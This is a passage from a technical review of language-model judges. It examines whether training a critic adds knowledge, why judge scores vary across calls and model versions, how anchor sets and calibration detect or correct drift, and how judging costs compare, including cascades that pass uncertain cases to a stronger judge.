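Part of judging is a general skill. Son and colleagues found that a model's score on an English judging benchmark was a better predictor of how well it judged Korean answers than its score on a Korean-language knowledge test. Training can improve this skill and teach a model to use a rating scale properly or follow a format. These gains are useful but easy to mistake for new knowledge.

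In tests of Prometheus 2, the critic trained on GPT-4's feedback, the critics graded Korean answers from 1 to 5. A grade counted as correct if it was within half a point of the human average.

| | Correct grades, per cent | Unusable output, per cent | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, untrained as a judge | 20.3 | 64.3 | 0.26 |
| Prometheus 2 7B | 46.5 | 7.7 | 0.43 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, untrained as a judge | 22.8 | 19.6 | 0.27 |
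| Prometheus 2 8x7B | 46.5 | 20.9 | 0.41 |

Training more than doubled the accuracy of both models, but the 7B model's whole gain may come from producing usable output more often. If unusable output counted as wrong, the untrained 7B model was correct on 20.3 / 35.7 = 57 per cent of the answers it managed to grade, compared with 46.5 / 92.3 = 50 per cent after training. The answers that the untrained model managed to grade may have been easier. The larger model's share of unusable output hardly changed, so formatting cannot explain its gain. It may have learned to use the scale more as people do, to recognise better answers, or both.

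A better test would have the base model attempt each question many times, then separate the questions it sometimes solves from those it never does. Researchers could measure how much training improved the judge on each group separately, since an average over both would not show where it improved. The questions would need to be new so that the judge could not rely on memorised solutions. If it improved only on the questions the base model sometimes solves, training would mainly have helped it use what it already knew. That may be what happened with J1, the critic that learned to write its own reference answers from rewards for its verdicts. Improvement on the other group would be evidence that the judge had gained new knowledge or a way to check answers without solving the problem.

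When a prompted judge cannot solve the problems it is judging, a stronger base model is worth trying, but the new judge needs to be checked against human labels before it replaces the old one. A small trained critic that does well on style or instruction following may still be unable to judge difficult mathematics. One reason for caution is that CritiqueLLM's critiques made answers worse on reasoning tasks.

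Training can add knowledge if the labels contain information that the base model lacked. *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* (2026) attempts this for research proposals. Models from three families look at later evidence about two proposals and vote on which was better. The judge then learns from the majority verdict without seeing that evidence. It estimates each proposal's position on six criteria, written ŝ(A) and ŝ(B), and combines the differences using learned weights w. Leaving out some additional rules, the probability that it prefers A is

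p = σ(w · (ŝ(A) − ŝ(B))),

where σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The later evidence can teach the judge that, say, feasibility matters more than novelty. But if the judge misjudges how feasible a proposal is, better weights cannot correct the mistake.

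## Stability and reproducibility of scores

The 2024 position paper criticized GPT-4's evaluations as unstable and hard to reproduce. At least four different problems fit that description. The table illustrates them with the file-opening function from the first section and a judge that scores code from 1 to 10.

| Problem | Example | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated calls give different scores | The function gets a 4, and a minute later a 6 | Temperature 0, averaging, or special serving software |
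| The provider changes the model but keeps its name | The function got a 6 in March and gets a 4 in June | Dated model versions and regular checks on fixed answers |
| The team replaces the judge with a newer version | The old judge gives a 6 and the new one a 4 | Recalibrating, or scoring everything again |
| The provider withdraws the model | Nobody can repeat the original scoring | Holding the weights |

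Averaging helps only with repeated calls, because the other three problems affect every call in the same way.

### Why the same request can get different scores

The most familiar cause is the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how much chance enters into each token. The model gives every possible next token a number y, and the software turns these numbers into probabilities:

p_i = exp(y_i / T) / Σⱼ exp(y_j / T)

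Suppose a judge is about to write its score. The logit for "6" is 0.5 higher than the logit for "7", and no other token is likely. The judge writes 6 with probability 0.62 at temperature 1, 0.73 at temperature 0.5, and 0.99 at temperature 0.1. At temperature 0, the software picks the token with the highest logit.

*Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) reports a small test of this effect. One judge scored 30 answers five times at each of three temperatures. The standard deviation of the five scores averaged 0.07 at temperature 0, 0.59 at 0.5 and 1.01 at 1. The average scores ranked the answers about equally well at all three temperatures. However, the answers were easy to rank because they came from three widely separated levels.

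Even at temperature 0 the scores varied a little, although the judge had no random choices left to make. The remaining variation comes from rounding. Computers store numbers to a limited precision, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. With three significant digits,

(1230 + 4) + 4 → 1230 + 4 → 1230

1230 + (4 + 4) → 1230 + 8 → 1240.

If the computer adds the two 4s to the large number one at a time, rounding removes each of them, but if it adds the 4s together first, their sum is large enough to change the result.

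*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), a report from the AI company Thinking Machines, shows that the order of the additions varies mainly because the batch size changes. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the fastest way to divide the work depends on how many there are. Each core of the graphics processor can handle a whole sum when the batch is large, but several cores may share a sum and combine their partial results when it is small, so the additions happen in a different order. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, which the user can neither see nor control. Many people had assumed that the order varies because the cores work at the same time and finish in a different order on each run, but the same matrix multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on a graphics processor, gave exactly the same result every time.

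The resulting differences are tiny and matter only when two tokens are almost equally likely, which happens sooner or later in a long text. Thinking Machines asked Qwen3-235B, a large open-weight model, to describe the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature 0, and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 said that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and 8 said "New York City". Each later token depends on the text so far, so the versions drifted further apart. A judge that writes a long critique before its score therefore has more chances to diverge than one that writes only the score.

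In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) ran five hosted models ten times on eight multiple-choice tasks at temperature 0. Accuracy on some tasks differed by up to 15 percentage points between runs, and longer outputs varied more. GPT-4o gave the same answer in all ten runs on only half of 100 college mathematics questions. When the team ran one of the five models, Llama 3 8B, on their own machines without the usual speed optimisations, the results were identical.

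Running a model locally doesn't guarantee identical outputs, because the popular serving programs also group requests into batches. Thinking Machines solved this by rewriting the three operations that involve long sums so that each adds in the same order whatever the batch size. In the attention step, for example, ordinary software may split 1,000 stored positions into four blocks of 250 when the server is quiet and use fewer blocks when it is busy. The rewritten version always uses blocks of 256, which gives three full blocks and one of 232. With these changes, all 1,000 texts about Feynman were identical.

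The fix makes the model slower. Generating 1,000 short answers with Qwen3-8B on one processor took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first version of the fix and 42 seconds with an improved one. The developers had done little to optimise it, so the slowdown may shrink. Users of a hosted model can't install the fix themselves.

### How often judges change their verdicts

Studies from 2026 that ran judges repeatedly on the same comparisons show large differences in how consistent their verdicts are. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran four judges ten times each at temperature 0 on Google's cloud platform. The judges compared answers from ten models with a fixed set of baseline answers. On the benchmark Arena-Hard, the verdicts of Claude Haiku 4.5 flipped 0.13 per cent of the time, those of Gemini 2.5 Pro 4.9 per cent, and those of Claude Sonnet 4.5 up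 to about 10 per cent. Ayyagari suspects that batching and similar effects cause the flips but did not test this.

The flips were concentrated in a few comparisons. On those where Gemini changed its verdict, the flip rate was about 40 per cent, which implies that it was inconsistent on only about one comparison in eight. Its rankings were therefore steady, with the same models in its top three, top five and so on in all ten runs, though neighbours lower down sometimes swapped places. The two Sonnet judges were less steady, and their top three or top five differed in about half of all pairs of runs.

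Gemini's ranking was uncertain mainly because each benchmark has a limited number of prompts, not because scores varied between repeated calls. Four to six of the nine gaps between neighbouring models were too small to be statistically reliable, and a perfectly repeatable judge would have had the same problem. *MÖVE* (2026), a German public-sector benchmark, reports similar results for GPT-4o mini, which scored 200 examples per task ten times. The noise in its scores was small compared with the gap between the best and worst models, but about as large as typical gaps between neighbours.

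Other tests confirm that judges differ in how consistently they score the same answer. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) had three judges score 15 Thai bar-exam answers three times each at temperature 0. On a scale where 1 means perfect self-agreement, Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.998, Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.945 and GPT-5.4 Pro 0.877. Harder questions seem to reduce consistency. Across 16 of the judges that Norman and colleagues tested, average self-agreement at temperature 0 was 0.943 on MT-Bench and 0.911 on the harder JudgeBench.

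Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, studied close calls. GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini each compared 29 pairs of good answers 50 times. If a judge gives n_A verdicts for one answer, n_B for the other and n_tie ties in N trials, its flip rate is

1 − max(n_A, n_B, n_tie) / N.

At temperature 1, the flip rate averaged 13.6 per cent. At temperature 0, with ten trials per pair, it fell to 2.8 per cent for GPT-4o mini and 7.9 per cent for GPT-4.1 mini. These figures may overstate the random variation, because Yagubyan also shuffled the order of the answers between trials. A judge that always preferred the first answer would appear to flip about half the time, even if it responded identically to every repeated prompt.

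The usual remedy is to call the judge several times and take the majority verdict. If every pair had the average flip rate, and the calls were independent, three votes would match the long-run majority with probability

0.864³ + 3 × 0.864² × 0.136 ≈ 0.95.

In practice it took 11 votes to reach 95 per cent. Verdicts on most pairs hardly varied, but about a quarter of pairs had flip rates above 20 per cent. For the less stable half of the pairs, even 50 votes were sometimes not enough. Extra calls are worth making only for pairs where the first few verdicts disagree. If the votes are still almost evenly split after the extra calls, the best verdict is probably a tie.

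### When the model behind a name changes

*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) provides the best-known evidence that hosted models change over time. It compares the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. Users could request either version by date, but a program that specified only "gpt-4" would switch from one to the other when OpenAI updated the service.

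One of their tests asked whether numbers such as 17,077 were prime. In the first version of the paper, every number tested was prime, and the June model did far worse than the March one. In response, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor tested 500 composite (non-prime) numbers in AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* They found that the March model almost always guessed "prime" and the June model almost always guessed "composite". They argued that the model's behaviour had changed but that there was no evidence it had lost any ability.

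Chen and colleagues later repeated the test with 500 primes and 500 composites. Accuracy still fell, from 84.0 per cent in March to 51.1 per cent in June. The June model labelled 98.7 per cent of the numbers composite, and its replies no longer included working, so their average length fell from 638 characters to 4. The March result appears to contradict the critics, since a model that always guessed "prime" would have scored only 50 per cent.

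The difference probably comes from the choice of composites. Narayanan and Kapoor left out every number with a factor below 30. Chen and colleagues drew theirs from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, about 95 per cent of which have such a factor. The March model could identify 16,450 as even, but this doesn't show that it could recognise a composite with no small factors.

Who was right about GPT-4's abilities matters little to someone using it as a judge. If it grades more strictly in June than in March, the two months' scores are not comparable, even if a different prompt could still produce the old scores.

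When scores fall, an anchor set can help a team tell whether the answers have become worse or the judge has become stricter. Yitao Li's *Who Drifted* (2026) defines an anchor set as a fixed collection of human-labeled answers, chosen before monitoring starts and never used to tune the system. The current judge rescores one of these answers at regular intervals. Because the answers and their labels stay the same, only a change in the judge can move the scores, apart from random variation.

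Suppose the average score for new answers falls from 7.2 to 6.6. If the anchor scores haven't changed, the new answers are probably worse. If the anchor scores also fell by 0.6, the judge has probably become stricter. If they fell by 0.4, both the judge and the quality of the answers may have changed, but the team can't safely attribute the other 0.2 to the answers, because a new judge may not shift all scores by the same amount.

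### An audit of twelve essay judges

*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, August 2026) measured the effect of version changes. Its hypotheses and analysis were preregistered, meaning they were fixed before data collection. Twelve judges from four providers scored 2,377 student essays at least three times each. The main set was 977 Portuguese practice essays for a Brazilian school-leaving exam, which have human scores from 0 to 1,000.

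The judges differed most in severity, the tendency to score higher or lower than people do. Llama 3.3 70B scored the Portuguese essays 30 points above the human average, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them 189 points below it, a difference of 219 points between the two judges. Such constant differences do not affect correlation, and the judges' correlations with the human scores all lay between 0.47 and 0.56. A team that chose its judge by correlation alone could easily miss the difference in severity.

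Five pairs of judges were older and newer models from the same provider, and all five showed a shift larger than chance could explain.

| Change of version | Shift in average score, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 → 4.5 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 → 4.6 | −133 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 → 4.6 | −19 |
| Amazon Nova Lite → Nova 2 Lite | +125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B → Llama 4 Maverick | −71 |

The shifts have no common direction. Sonnet became more lenient with one update and much stricter with the next. A school that switched from Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 between two year groups would have seen average scores fall by 133 points even if the students had written equally well. Agreement with people also changed measurably in four of the five cases, contrary to Sunkavalli's prediction that updates would change severity but leave agreement about the same.

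All the judges ran on one hosted platform, so the audit can't distinguish changes in the weights from changes in the serving software. To detect unannounced changes, Sunkavalli had every judge score the same 12 essays at temperature 0 at the start, middle and end of data collection. The checks found no such change in any judge's scoring. However, the provider restricted access to Sonnet 4 after it had scored the Portuguese essays. The model refused all 12 test essays, so the audit has no usable English scores from it. Similarly, Google's platform retired an older Gemini model during Ayyagari's study, which ruled out a planned comparison of Gemini versions.

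Sunkavalli then tested two remedies on the audit's data. One was a small monitor, in which both versions score the same 20 essays and a statistical test checks whether the average difference is zero. It would detect each of the four larger shifts at least 86 per cent of the time. The 19-point Opus shift needed about 100 essays, and a short calculation shows why. If the differences for single essays have a standard deviation of 47 points, the lowest value in the audit, the standard error of their average is

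47 / √20 ≈ 10.5 points with 20 essays, and 47 / √100 = 4.7 points with 100.

A 19-point shift is less than twice the first figure but four times the second.

The other remedy was to calibrate each judge by calculating the average difference between its scores and human scores on the same essays, then subtracting that difference from every later score. With 100 human-scored essays for each version, the false 133-point fall shrank to 0.1 points on average, and in a single use the error would usually be within 13 points.

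Calibration did much less to correct individual scores. Across the judges, the typical error fell from 191 points to 167 with 10 calibration essays, and to 160 with 100. With a pass mark of 600, Nova Lite wrongly failed 56 per cent of all essays before calibration. Afterwards it wrongly failed 10 per cent and wrongly passed 16 per cent, still too many mistakes for a judge that alone decides who passes.

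### Origin, order and resolution

Subtracting one number from every score assumes that the old and new judges differ by the same amount on every answer. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, tested this assumption in October 2026. They write a judge's score for an item x as

s(x) = g(w · z(x) + b).

Here z(x) holds the judge's assessments of separate qualities, such as soundness and novelty, w holds the weight of each quality, and b is a constant. The function g turns the result into a score that never falls as the result rises. A new version of the judge can change b, w or g, and each change needs a different response.

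Take three research proposals. The old judge weights soundness and novelty equally, with b = 0, and reports the result unchanged.

| Proposal | Soundness | Novelty | Old score | Origin: b = 1 | Order: weights ¼ and ¾ | Resolution: g nearly flat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 2 | 6 | 7 | 4 | 6 |
| B | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 6 |

If only the origin moves, every score rises by 1, and subtracting 1 restores the old scale. If the weights change, B overtakes A. A conversion table can't fix this in general, because two proposals with the same old score may get different scores under the new weights, so the new judge has to score every proposal again. In the last column, g(u) = 6 + 0.1 × (u − 4), rounded to a whole number. The new judge may assess soundness and novelty as well as before, but all three proposals get a 6, and no later adjustment to the scores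 can separate them.

Zhang and Yang looked for these patterns in three pairs of open-weight judges with fixed weights. The judges scored research proposals derived from machine-learning conference submissions, for which human reviewers had already recorded scores and faults. The table gives results for 220 proposals with the Qwen and Gemma pairs and 300 with the Mistral pair.

| | Average shift, in standard deviations | Kendall's tau, old against new | Change in the top 30 per cent | Tied pairs, per cent |
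|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 → 3.6 | 0.33 more lenient | 0.61 | 37 per cent | 18 |
| Gemma 3 → 4 | 0.11 stricter, possibly zero | 0.51 | 39 per cent | 26 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 → 3.2 | 0.45 more lenient | 0.18 | 59 per cent | 86 |

Qwen's scores mainly shifted as a whole, with the new version more lenient towards weak, middling and strong proposals alike. Calibrating on 40 or more typical proposals usually removed most of the average difference between versions, but it did not correct the differences on individual proposals. Even a linear conversion fitted to all the data explained less than 8 per cent of the variation in how far their scores moved.

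Gemma's average score barely changed between versions, but the new version was 0.80 standard deviations stricter than the old one on the proposals that human reviewers had rated lowest, and 0.43 more lenient on those they had rated highest. This may well be an improvement, because the new version was also much better at separating sound proposals from flawed ones. However, more than a third of the top 30 per cent changed, so the two versions' scores are not interchangeable, even though their averages are similar.

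The new version of Mistral gave 93 per cent of the 300 proposals the same score, so its scores could no longer distinguish most of them. It still wrote a specific explanation for each proposal, and when asked only to list faults, it found more in the flawed proposals than in the sound ones. It was therefore still usable for critiques, but not for scoring. Changing the temperature did not help. Rewording the prompt restored some of the spread, and the same model scored code reviews without this problem, so the failure depended on the prompt and the task as well as the weights.

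Random variation accounts for part of the turnover in the table. Zhang and Yang used a temperature of 0.6, so the top 30 per cent also changed when the same version scored the proposals twice. Replacing the judge changed more of the top 30 per cent than rescoring did, by 12 percentage points for Qwen, 35 for Gemma and 14 for Mistral. Most of Mistral's 59 per cent turnover therefore reflects noise and ties that would also appear with a single version. The collapse onto one score is much stronger evidence against the new version.

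Zhang and Yang also tested whether differences in knowledge caused the two versions of a judge to disagree. Giving both versions the same background facts about each proposal barely reduced the disagreement, and irrelevant facts in the same format had at least as much effect.

They propose a check of about 200 calls before a new judge takes over. Both versions score a small anchor set, which in the study had 12 sound proposals, 12 flawed ones and 24 ordinary ones. The team then asks three questions in order:

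1. Do more than half of the new scores fall on one value, or do the sound and flawed anchors get nearly the same scores? If so, the team should not use the new judge.
2. Do the two versions rank the anchors less alike than either version does when it scores them twice? If so, the team should score everything again or keep the old judge.
3. Do the versions place more than 10 per cent of the anchors on different sides of the pass mark? If so, the team should calibrate the new judge.

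Zhang and Yang chose the check's thresholds after seeing much of their data, then applied them unchanged to two pairs of hosted models. GPT-5.5 was 0.45 standard deviations stricter than GPT-5.4 on the anchors, and the check indicated that calibration was needed. In a larger test, 33 per cent of proposals passed under one version and failed under the other, and calibration reduced this to 19 per cent. Calibration was the right kind of remedy, but the check had underestimated the problem, since only 12.5 per cent of the anchors had switched between pass and fail.

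The second question may be too strict. On the full set of proposals, all three open-weight pairs would have failed it, including Qwen, which Zhang and Yang treat as a case for calibration. Teams that compare averages could reasonably skip the question, but teams that select the best items should take it seriously.

### What frozen weights can and cannot do

Anyone can download and keep the weights of the Qwen, Gemma and Mistral models. A team that stores a judge's weights is safe from silent updates and withdrawal. If it also keeps the prompt, serving software and hardware the same, it can repeat an old evaluation almost exactly. But adopting a newer judge or retraining a critic changes the weights, so scores shift just as they would after a provider's update.

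The main advantage of holding the weights is that the old judge stays available. The team can run it alongside the new version, and can still use it years later to score a new system on the old scale. With a hosted judge, the team has to score its anchor set with the old version before the provider withdraws it, and afterwards has only those stored scores to link the two scales.

Singh and colleagues found that a judge trained on older answers does worse on stronger models' answers than a freshly trained one, which is a drawback of keeping a judge frozen. A sensible compromise is to keep the same judge throughout a project or school year, then replace it at a planned time and link the two scales with anchors.

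### Scores that are repeatable but wrong

Repeating a measurement removes only the errors that vary from one repetition to the next. If a judge's scores are off by b points on average, and repeated scores for the same answer have a variance of σ², the typical error of the average of k scores is

√(b² + σ² / k),

leaving out any errors that are specific to each answer. In the essay audit, σ² averaged 1,877 across the judges, and b was −189 for Sonnet 4.6. With these figures, ten scores per essay instead of one would reduce the typical error only from about 194 points to 190. In Sunkavalli's words, "replication sharpens a biased estimate".

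High repeatability can also make a poor judge look trustworthy. Norman and colleagues tested 16 judges for consistency, and Qwen 3 8B, one of the two position-biased judges from the first section, had the highest self-agreement, at 0.992 on MT-Bench. But its kappa of 0.289 on JudgeBench was the third lowest of all 21 judges in the study.

Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, found the same pattern in open-weight judges running locally. Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5-7B each scored 300 answers three times from 0 to 100. Llama gave the same score every time for 97.3 per cent of the answers, and Qwen for 92.3 per cent. Nine people also scored every answer, and their scores correlated with each other at 0.967 on average. Llama's scores correlated with the average human score at only 0.275, and Qwen's at 0.340. Llama's scores were also 23 points too high on average.

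## What evaluation costs

In 2023 cost was one of the main reasons for training critics. Providers charge for the tokens a model reads (input) and, at a higher rate, for the tokens it writes (output). The bill for n calls is therefore

cost = n × (t_in × p_in + t_out × p_out),

where t_in and t_out are the numbers of tokens per call and p_in and p_out are the prices per token. One call rarely costs more than a few cents, but an ordinary evaluation can take tens of thousands of them.

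### How the calls multiply

Suppose a team ranks 10 models on 1,000 questions by comparing every pair of models in both orders. Ten models make 10 × 9 / 2 = 45 pairs, so the judge has to make

45 × 1,000 × 2 = 90,000 calls.

If each call has 2,000 input tokens (the instructions, the question and two answers) and produces a 300-token critique with a verdict, the whole tournament uses 180 million input tokens and 27 million output tokens.

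*Scaling Down to Scale Up* (Irugalbandara, Mahendra and colleagues, 2023) gives GPT-4's price in December 2023 as $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens. The prices for GPT-4o and for gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight model rented from a cloud service, come from *Enabling Multilingual Privacy Policy Audits* (Moran, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026). The table takes the price of a current frontier model from Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, and the price of GPT-6 Luna, a small hosted model, from OpenAI's price list.

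| Judge | Input / output price per million tokens | Cost of the tournament |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, December 2023 | $30 / $60 | $7,020 |
| GPT-4o | $2.50 / $10 | $720 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | $2,520 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | $32 |
| gpt-oss-120B | $0.05 / $0.27 | $16 |

These figures are approximate, because models divide the same text into different numbers of tokens. The tournament costs about 430 times less with gpt-oss-120B than it did with GPT-4, and Norman and colleagues found gpt-oss-120B a better judge than GPT-4o on JudgeBench. But a cheap model can still be a poor judge. In Han and Kim's study, Luna's ranking of nine chatbots barely resembled the human ranking.

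The evaluation's design can matter as much as the price. Grading each answer separately would take 10,000 calls instead of the tournament's 90,000. Adding an eleventh model would take another 1,000 calls with separate grading but 20,000 in the tournament, because the new model has to be compared twice with each of the other ten on every question.

Judging each rubric item in its own call also raises the cost, but by less than it raises the number of calls. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) ran the same judges both ways on nine sets of human-graded work. Separate calls cost about 1.8 times as much as whole-rubric calls for both GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, probably because a judge has to generate reasoning and text about each item either way.

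Teams that cannot afford a full evaluation often run part of one. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) reports that contributors checking a new benchmark often used a random 10 to 20 per cent of the data, or as much as $100 would buy. With a tenth of the questions, the random error in an average score is about 3.2 (√10) times as large, and rare but important cases may not appear.

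### Reasoning tokens and discounts

Many current models reason before they answer. The user may never see this text, but providers generally bill it as output. If Fable 5.2 wrote 2,000 reasoning tokens per call (an assumption), the tournament would cost

180 × $8 + 207 × $40 = $9,720,

which is almost four times the figure in the table and more than GPT-4 cost in 2023.

How much the cost rises depends on the model and its settings. When Rao and Callison-Burch raised the reasoning effort from medium to high, the cost of running Gemini 3.8 Flash roughly doubled, while Luna's rose by about a quarter. The price per token is therefore a poor guide to the price of a judgment, and a team can budget more accurately by first running about a hundred typical cases.

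Two discounts can lower this cost. OpenAI offers half its standard rates for work that can wait. Providers also charge much less for input that they have recently processed and stored. Anthropic charges $0.20 per million tokens to reread such text, compared with $8 for new input. If 1,200 of the 2,000 input tokens were fixed instructions, this would save about $840 of the $2,520, before the charge for storing them. To get the discount, the fixed instructions have to come first in the prompt and the answers last.

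*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao et al., 2026) measured the cost of verdicts. The judges returned a verdict and probabilities without a critique, and the reasoning models in the table ran at low effort. Jev, the decision model from the first section, generates no text.

| Judge | Fee per 1,000 verdicts | Median wait, seconds | RewardBench, per cent correct | JudgeBench, per cent correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
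| Jev | $0.04 | 0.15 | 92.5 | 78.6 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | $0.39 | 0.55 | 89.1 | 64.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | $0.51 | 0.87 | 92.1 | 76.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $6.09 | 1.74 | 92.9 | 93.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $12.18 | 1.89 | 92.5 | 93.1 |

On RewardBench, which mostly tests ordinary preferences, GPT-6 Astra cost 277 times as much as Jev and was no more accurate. On JudgeBench, where the judge often has to work out the answer, Astra scored about 15 points higher than Jev, but GPT-5.6 Sol did as well as Astra at half the price.

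### When a trained critic pays for itself

A team that trains its own critic pays most of the cost before the first evaluation. It has to buy critiques from a stronger model, rent processors for training, and pay the people who prepare the data and find out why the first attempts failed. After that, each call is cheap. Let F be this fixed cost, c_t the cost of a call to the trained critic, and c_p the cost of a call to the prompted judge it replaces. The two options cost the same after n* calls, when

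F + n* × c_t = n* × c_p, so n* = F / (c_p − c_t).

CritiqueLLM used about 36,000 training examples. At Fable 5.2's prices, and with calls the same length as before, generating that many critiques would cost $0.028 each, or about $1,000 in total. If training runs cost another $1,000 and staff time costs $8,000, F is about $10,000. If a rented processor costs $2 an hour and handles 20,000 calls in that time, c_t is $0.0001. The next table uses these figures throughout and changes only the judge that the critic replaces.

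| Prompted judge | Cost per call | Calls to break even | Tournaments to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, December 2023 | $0.078 | 128,000 | 1.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $0.028 | 358,000 | 4 |
| GPT-4o | $0.008 | 1.3 million | 14 |
| gpt-oss-120B | $0.00018 | 120 million | about 1,400 |

A busy lab that would otherwise pay GPT-4's old price could recover the cost of training a critic within two tournaments. If the alternative were gpt-oss-120B, the lab would probably never recover it, and cost alone would be a poor reason to train. Staff time is the largest and least certain part of F. If staff time cost $2,000 instead of $8,000, every break-even point in the table would fall by 60 per cent.

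The calculation favours the trained critic by assuming that it judges as well as the model it replaces, although such critics often do badly outside their training data. It also assumes that the processor is always busy. A processor left running all month costs about $1,440, and if it handles only one tournament, each call costs $0.016 instead of $0.0001. Switching it off between evaluations avoids most of this extra cost.

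F recurs, because a critic needs retraining as the models it judges change. If each update costs $4,000 (another assumption), the team must make about 143,000 calls between updates to recover that money through savings over Fable 5.2. Price cuts to commercial models also raise the break-even point. With the same F, it would have been 287,000 calls at Fable 5.1's prices of $10 and $50 per million tokens, compared with 358,000 at Fable 5.2's prices of $8 and $40.

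Paying a provider to do the training is becoming harder. OpenAI charges $100 an hour to fine-tune its o4-mini model, but it is winding the service down and has closed it to new users.

A cheaper option is to use a judge that someone else has trained. Perplexity's Decider is a decision model built on the open-weight Qwen3.8-27B with 626,033 training examples. Perplexity spreads the cost of training over all its customers and charges $0.02 per million input tokens and nothing for output, so the tournament would cost $3.60. Rao and Callison-Burch compared the Decider with three low-priced general models and found it significantly more accurate in 8 of 27 comparisons and significantly less accurate in 5. The team would still have to check the Decider's accuracy on the team's own material, and the Decider doesn't write critiques.

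### Use as a training signal

Reinforcement learning takes far more judge calls than a benchmark. If a team trains a model on 10,000 prompts, with eight answers to each prompt and three passes through the data, the model produces 240,000 answers. Checking each answer against a 10-item rubric, one item at a time, takes 2.4 million calls, nearly 27 times as many as the tournament.

If calls were the same length as before, this would cost about $67,000 with Fable 5.2, $430 with gpt-oss-120B and $240 with the trained critic. The critic would save several times its $10,000 cost in one run compared with Fable 5.2, but less than $200 a run compared with gpt-oss-120B. The team has to pay for these calls again in each new training run, and most projects need several runs.

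Speed also matters, because training often has to wait for the rewards. At the median speeds in Li and colleagues' test, 2.4 million calls, run 100 at a time, take about 12.6 hours with GPT-6 Astra and one hour with Jev.

### Sending only uncertain cases to GPT-4

A team can also use a cheap judge for most cases and an expensive one for the rest. Huang and colleagues, who showed how badly four early trained judges did outside their own tests, proposed a method of this kind called CascadedEval. A small trained judge evaluates every case, and GPT-4 re-evaluates those on which the small judge seems unsure. If the small judge passes on a share e of the cases, the average cost per case is

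c_small + e × c_large.

The method measures uncertainty by entropy. At each step t, the judge gives every possible next token v a probability p_t(v). For an evaluation T tokens long, the average entropy is

SE = −(1/T) Σ_t Σ_v p_t(v) log p_t(v).

If only two tokens are possible and their probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01, the entropy is 0.06. If the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, it is 0.67, close to the maximum of 0.69. Low entropy therefore means that the judge is confident. However, Huang and colleagues describe the more accurate half of the cases as the half with "higher scores", which fits the formula only if they reversed the sign before ranking.

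Entropy also has an irrelevant component. A judge can be certain of its verdict but unsure how to phrase the explanation, and the average counts both kinds of uncertainty. Huang and colleagues try to correct for this sort of effect by subtracting the entropy that the base model, before its training as a judge, assigns to the same text:

SE-Cali = SE(trained judge) − SE(base model).

If the trained judge's entropy is 0.30 in two cases, and the base model's is 0.90 in the first and 0.35 in the second, the calibrated values are −0.60 and −0.05. Training made the judge much more certain in the first case, which suggests that the case resembles its training data. Training made it only slightly more certain in the second, so that is the case to send to GPT-4.

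The correction is sensible but made little difference. Across four test sets, JudgeLM's average accuracy on the half of the cases it was most confident about was 79.6 per cent when confidence was measured with plain entropy and 79.1 per cent with the calibrated version. For Auto-J, the figures were 73.6 and 74.0 per cent. Both measures worked much better than picking cases at random, which gave JudgeLM an accuracy of 68.4 per cent.

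Sending the less confident half to GPT-4 raised JudgeLM's average from 69.7 to 77.5 per cent, compared with 78.9 for GPT-4 alone. Part of this gain has nothing to do with entropy. If the team had sent a random half to GPT-4, the expected average would have been

(69.7 + 78.9) / 2 = 74.3 per cent.

Choosing the cases by confidence therefore added about 3.2 points. In the tournament, the method would have cut the GPT-4 bill from $7,020 to $3,510 and added a few dollars for the small judge.

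### Newer cascades

With CascadedEval, the team chooses in advance what share of the cases to send on, which was half in the main experiment. Li and colleagues instead set a confidence threshold, so the share varies with the difficulty of the material. Jev judges each pair in both orders. If p(A, B) is its probability that the first answer shown is better when A comes first, its average probability for A is

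½ [p(A, B) + 1 − p(B, A)].

For example, Jev might give A a probability of 0.97 when A comes first and 0.91 when B does. The average is 0.94, so with a threshold of 0.9, Jev's verdict stands. If the average for the preferred answer is below 0.9, GPT-6 Astra judges the pair without seeing Jev's verdict.

The researchers chose the 0.9 threshold using 96 pairs, then tested it on 1,610 others from RewardBench and JudgeBench. They later ran the cascade live on 570 pairs from two new sets, choosing stricter thresholds for each.

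| | Jev alone, per cent correct | Cascade, per cent correct | GPT-6 Astra alone, per cent correct | Pairs sent on, per cent | Fee, as per cent of GPT-6 Astra's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 92.8 | 93.7 | 92.4 | 25 | 27 |
| JudgeBench | 81.3 | 92.2 | 93.0 | 65 | 67 |
| Two new sets | 76.1 | 90.2 | 90.2 | 74 | 76 |

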